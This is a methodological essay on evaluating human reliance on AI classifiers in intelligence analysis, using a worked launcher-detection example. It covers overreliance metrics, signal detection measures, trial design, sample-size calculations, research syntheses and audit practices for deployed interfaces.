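Suppose an analyst sorts 100 vehicles into launchers and other vehicles, using a classifier that is right on 80 of them. She rejects 8 of its correct outputs and accepts 12 of its 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two categories, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong output.

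| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Outputs accepted / all outputs | (72 + 12) / 100 = 84% |
| Overreliance | Wrong outputs accepted / wrong outputs | 12 / 20 = 60% |
| Underreliance | Correct outputs rejected / correct outputs | 8 / 80 = 10% |
| Team accuracy | Right final answers / all cases | (72 + 8) / 100 = 80% |

Her 16 rejections corrected eight errors and introduced eight new ones, so the team is no more accurate than the classifier alone. If she is right on 70 of these cases without help, the classifier raises her accuracy by ten points. A supplier who reported only that gain could truthfully claim a large improvement while omitting that her review did not improve on the classifier's accuracy.

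Group averages can also hide differences between analysts. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports the share of participants who outperformed both their own first answers and the AI. It also reports the average margin over the better of the two.

Accuracy gives all errors equal weight. If a missed launcher adds 20 penalty points and a needless check adds 1, a team whose 20 errors include two missed launchers gets 58 points. A team whose 20 errors include ten missed launchers gets 210.

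### Changes of mind, and three ways to label them

Testers can record the analyst's answer before and after she sees the output. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three ways to label the possible outcomes. Ten studies used the "traditional" view, which considers only the output and the final answer. Ten used the "appropriateness" view, which considers only cases where either the first answer or the output was right, but not both. Two used the "dominance" view, which considers whether the technology's influence helped or harmed.

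The table applies the three views to the 100 vehicles, using an invented split of the analyst's first answers. It omits the two patterns in which she changes an answer that matches the classifier's, because neither occurs here.

| First answer | Output | Final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 58 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
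| Wrong | Right | Right | 14 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 8 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
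| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

Papers could also report different percentages of overreliance for the same behaviour. The analyst accepted 12 of 20 wrong outputs, so her overreliance is 60% in the traditional view. But she had made the same mistake on eight of those 12 cases before seeing the classifier's output. She was initially right on 12 of the 20 cases, and the classifier led her to the wrong answer on four of them, or 33%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the same four cases by all 34 initial disagreements, which gives 12%.

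A threat team needs the 60% because it shows what share of the classifier's errors get through. The 33% is a better guide to the harm from the display itself. Testers should publish the counts for every pattern so that readers can calculate either figure.

Several common measures cover only the disagreements:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the analyst corrects when the output is right, here 14 / 22, or 64%.
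- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that she keeps when the output is wrong, here 8 / 12, or 67%.
- The switch fraction is the share of all disagreements in which she adopts the classifier's answer, here 18 / 34, or 53%.
- Accuracy with initial disagreement is the share of disagreements that end in a right answer, here 22 / 34, or 65%.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits the two relative measures to Schemmer and colleagues, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for all four.

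An interface can improve one of these measures while worsening another. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown example-based explanations had higher relative AI reliance than those shown feature-based ones, but lower relative self-reliance than those shown no explanations. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) found that an AI playing devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance.

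A combined score can hide a failure to catch errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so explanations showed no sign of helping them catch errors.

Asking analysts for a first answer also changes the task, because it makes them think before they see the output. To test an interface that shows the output immediately, testers can compare aided analysts with a separate unaided group. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates acceptance by dividing the actual change in answers by the largest possible change. Suppose unaided analysts give the classifier's wrong answer on 40% of its errors, and aided analysts do so on 60%. Answers have moved 20 points out of a possible 60, so the estimated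 acceptance rate is 33%, the same figure as above.

### Telling better judgement from greater suspicion

Signal detection theory can describe how people treat advice as well as how they search for targets. *Beyond AI advice* counts accepting a correct output as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. Here *d′* measures how well the analyst tells correct outputs from wrong ones, and *c* how readily she accepts either. For the analyst in the example, the hit rate is 0.90 and the false-alarm rate is 0.60:

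d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03

c = −[z(0.90) + z(0.60)] / 2 = −0.77

The negative criterion means that she leans towards accepting. Two invented changes to the interface would both reduce her overreliance from 60% to 45%:

| Interface | Correct outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | d′ | c | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present display | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 1.03 | −0.77 | 80% |
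| General warning added | 65 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 1.01 | −0.38 | 76% |
| Sharper picture added | 72 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 1.41 | −0.58 | 83% |

The warning made the analyst more suspicious of every output, while the sharper picture helped her see which ones were wrong. Someone who looked only at overreliance would rate the two changes equally.

The formula fails if an analyst accepts all or none of the wrong outputs, because z is then infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the count and 1 to the total. An analyst who accepts 20 of 20 wrong outputs then has an acceptance rate of 20.5 / 21, or 0.98.

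The same theory can show how an interface affects the judgement about the item itself. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found similar overall accuracy with different designs, but people who saw recommendations, including domain experts, required less evidence before they decided. In a search for launchers, this could change the balance between misses and false alarms even if accuracy stayed the same.

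### Where the accuracy goes

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out a contradiction in the usual definition of overreliance. If a team does worse than the AI alone, its members should apparently have followed the AI more often. But researchers who examine the team's mistakes often find that most came from accepting wrong outputs, and conclude that its members should have followed the AI less.

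Guo and colleagues instead look only at disagreements. They compare how often a person follows the AI with how often an ideal decision-maker would, given the same information. If the ideal decision-maker in the example could always tell who was right, they would follow the classifier in 22 of the 34 disagreements, or 65%. The analyst followed it in 18, or 53%, so by this definition she relied on it too little, even though she accepted 60% of its errors.

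The method also divides the lost accuracy into two parts:

1. The ideal decision-maker is right on 92 cases, because the analyst and the classifier are both wrong on the other eight.
2. An ideal decision-maker who may follow the classifier in only 18 disagreements is right on 88.
3. The analyst is right on 80, which is also the result of always following the classifier.

Of the 12 points she lost, four came from following the classifier too rarely and eight from following it on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call these reliance loss and discrimination loss. They divide each by the possible gain over whichever of the two scores higher alone, which gives 4/12 and 8/12 here. The 92 is an upper limit, because it may be impossible to tell from a blurred picture which of the two is right. They also calculate a lower estimate by grouping similar cases.

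In a reanalysis of an experiment with law-school admission questions, people followed the AI too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by combining their answers with the AI's. A test like that can't show whether a display helps people improve on a classifier's results.

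### Time and trust

Testers should time the whole task, including checks and corrections. Dstl warns that although AI may shorten a decision from weeks to minutes, analysts then spend some of the time saved on working out how the AI reached its answer. A useful summary is the number of threats found per hour, reported beside the number missed, because an analyst can work faster by checking less.

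Trust questionnaires are easy to run, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed included some kind of self-report. But people may trust a system because it agrees with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its advice, which means stated reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, so designing a display to maximise the questionnaire score might discourage checking. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why analysts dislike a display than for choosing between displays.

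### Designing the trial

A sound trial randomly assigns analysts to work without the classifier, with the current interface, or with the new one, and gives every group the same cases. The unaided group shows which mistakes analysts would make anyway. Testers should choose the main measure and the smallest improvement worth having before they see any results.

The test cases need a realistic share of threats, because people search less carefully when targets are rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) examines how an imbalance between categories affects whether people rely on AI appropriately, and how it interacts with their neglect of base rates.

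The planted errors must include both false positives and false negatives, with separate results for each. The best ones to use are errors the classifier made on labelled items. Reversing one of the classifier's correct labels is easier, but it may create a mistake the classifier would never make, with a score and an explanation that don't fit the new label.

The participants should be working analysts. In 20 of the 22 studies in the review, they were lay people or crowd workers, and seven studies simulated the AI. The phishing-triage trial is a better model because it used professional analysts and included a group that worked unaided, though each analyst saw only two planted errors.

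*AI-assisted risk assessment in investigative contexts* (Akue, 2026), a master's project at Brunel University, shows how small such studies can be. It sought at least 120 people with experience in policing or intelligence, about 24 for each of five conditions. All participants read the same ambiguous counter-terrorism case, and four of the five groups also see a simulated risk score. This design can test whether a score changes decisions, but it can't measure overreliance because the case has no right answer.

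### How many errors the trial needs

Only cases where the classifier is wrong provide evidence about overreliance. In the example, analysts accepted 12 of the classifier's 20 errors. That gives an estimated rate of 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

To compare two groups, testers can calculate the number of error cases that each one needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

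Here p₁ and p₂ are the two overreliance rates. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false finding, and 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall from 60% to 45%,

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170

Each group therefore needs about 170 error cases. This assumes that every answer is independent, but some analysts accept more errors than others, so ten answers from one analyst tell testers less than one answer from each of ten. The usual correction multiplies the total by

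1 + (k − 1)ρ

where *k* is the number of error cases per analyst and ρ is the correlation between one analyst's answers. With ten error cases each and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each group then needs about 323 error cases, or 33 analysts instead of 17.

This takes longer when the classifier is accurate, because its errors are rare. For the next table, we assume that testers wait for errors to occur naturally and that each case takes two minutes.

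| Classifier accuracy | Cases per group for 323 errors | Analyst time per group |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,615 | 54 hours |
| 90% | 3,230 | 108 hours |
| 95% | 6,460 | 215 hours |
| 99% | 32,300 | 1,077 hours |

False negatives can be even rarer. The classifier in the screening example misses ten threats in 10,000 items, so collecting 323 naturally occurring misses would require 323,000 items.

Planting errors makes testing cheaper, but it also makes the classifier look less accurate. If testers add ten errors to 200 cases that already contain ten, a 95% accurate classifier appears to be about 90% accurate, and analysts may become more careful than they would be at work. Longer sessions with fewer planted errors reduce this problem. Testers can also have each analyst use both interfaces, with different cases and in random order. This reduces the effect of differences between analysts, although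 what analysts learn from one interface may affect how they use the other.

### What experiments have found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed the differences between these conditions as Hedges' *g*, roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

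People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. When the task was to choose between fixed options, the category closest to classifier work, they did worse by 0.27. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average.

The result depended strongly on who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. In one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly by themselves and 90% with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time by themselves and 69% with help, which was still below the AI's accuracy.

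Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and their results varied widely. An agency should therefore measure its own analysts and classifier separately before assuming that human review will improve accuracy. The researchers add that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, which barely affect average accuracy.

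The same team's newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again outperformed people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. The researchers treat these findings as exploratory.

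This is only indirect evidence about classifiers, because the synthesis excluded simple ones. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. The shared pattern still matters because the two sets of studies are almost entirely separate.

### Doubts about experiments on intelligence work

Dstl's researchers tried controlled experiments on AI in intelligence analysis and found them less helpful than they had hoped. Few military staff are free to take part, getting permission takes a long time, and the experiments may not produce enough data for statistical significance. The researchers also consider many laboratory studies of bias too unrealistic to help much in producing intelligence.

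They prefer to test tools with real users in realistic settings, collect feedback and test again. They suggest using the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire about how demanding a task is, before analysts start using a tool and at intervals afterwards. Analysts should help choose the measures, and the organisers should assure them that nobody is judging their performance.

The calculation supports the concern about sample size. Field tests can reveal problems that a laboratory test would miss, such as an explanation hidden in a menu that nobody opens. But an analyst who accepts every output may report a very low workload, so the workload questionnaire can't replace counting the wrong outputs that analysts accept when the correct answers can be established.

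### Monitoring the interface in use

A trial covers a few weeks, but analysts may use the interface for years, so the software should log the output, the classifier's version, the analyst's decision, the time taken and any evidence opened. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) notes that deployed systems can record the human's judgement, the AI's output and the final decision. The correct answer has to come from later validation or a consensus of experts.

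Overreliance occurs only where the analyst and the classifier agree, but supervisors naturally review disagreements. In the 100-case example, a review of the 16 disagreements would uncover eight wrong final answers and miss the other 12. An audit should therefore include a random sample of agreed cases, labelled by people who see neither the classifier's output nor the analyst's decision. If auditors check half of the 84 agreed cases, they will find about six classifier errors that the analyst accepted, which implies about 12 in total. The analyst rejected another eight classifier errors, so the estimated overreliance rate is 12 / 20, or 60%.

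Audits need to be much larger when threats are rare. If auditors find no threats in 300 randomly chosen cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In the screening example, about one unflagged item in a thousand is a threat, so nearly three out of four samples of 300 would contain none. Auditors can take more items from just below the threshold, where missed threats are more likely, if they correct for this when estimating the overall rate.

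Planted errors give quicker results because the organisers already know the answers. If 20 analysts each review 100 items a day and one item in 200 is a planted error, the analysts will see ten a day and reach 170 in 17 working days. The organisers should tell analysts that planted cases exist, use old cases that nobody can mistake for a new emergency, and intercept the planted cases before anyone acts on them. Using the results to discipline individuals would encourage analysts to look for planted cases instead of real threats.

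The log can also show signs of drift, such as faster decisions, fewer opened pictures or a rise in agreement. These are reasons to investigate, because the same change can occur when the analyst's decisions get better or worse. In the example, agreement would rise from 84% to 92% either if the analyst stopped rejecting correct outputs or if she stopped catching errors. Accuracy would rise to 88% in the first case and fall to 72% in the second.

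Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, offer a measure of how much the person contributes to the outcomes:

human contribution = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final action, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's information and output are known. The analyst's contribution is H(Z | Y) divided by H(Z). It is 0 if the system alone determines the action and 1 if the system has no influence. Suppose half the outputs are "launcher" and the analyst overrules both kinds at the same rate. If Y includes only the label, her contribution is 0.63 when she overrules 16% of outputs and 0.14 when she overrules 2%.

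A fall from 0.63 to 0.14 could be an early sign that review has become a formality. But the measure doesn't distinguish good corrections from bad ones, so an analyst who overruled outputs at random would get a high score. Douer and Meyer caution that the measure requires stable conditions, so a team should calculate it separately for each version of the classifier.

When such a sign appears, the team should first check the classifier on newly labelled items and then test the analysts with planted errors. If the classifier has become less accurate, it may need recalibration or retraining. If its accuracy hasn't dropped but analysts are accepting more errors, the team should look for a cause in the display, the workload or the time since the analysts' last practice session.
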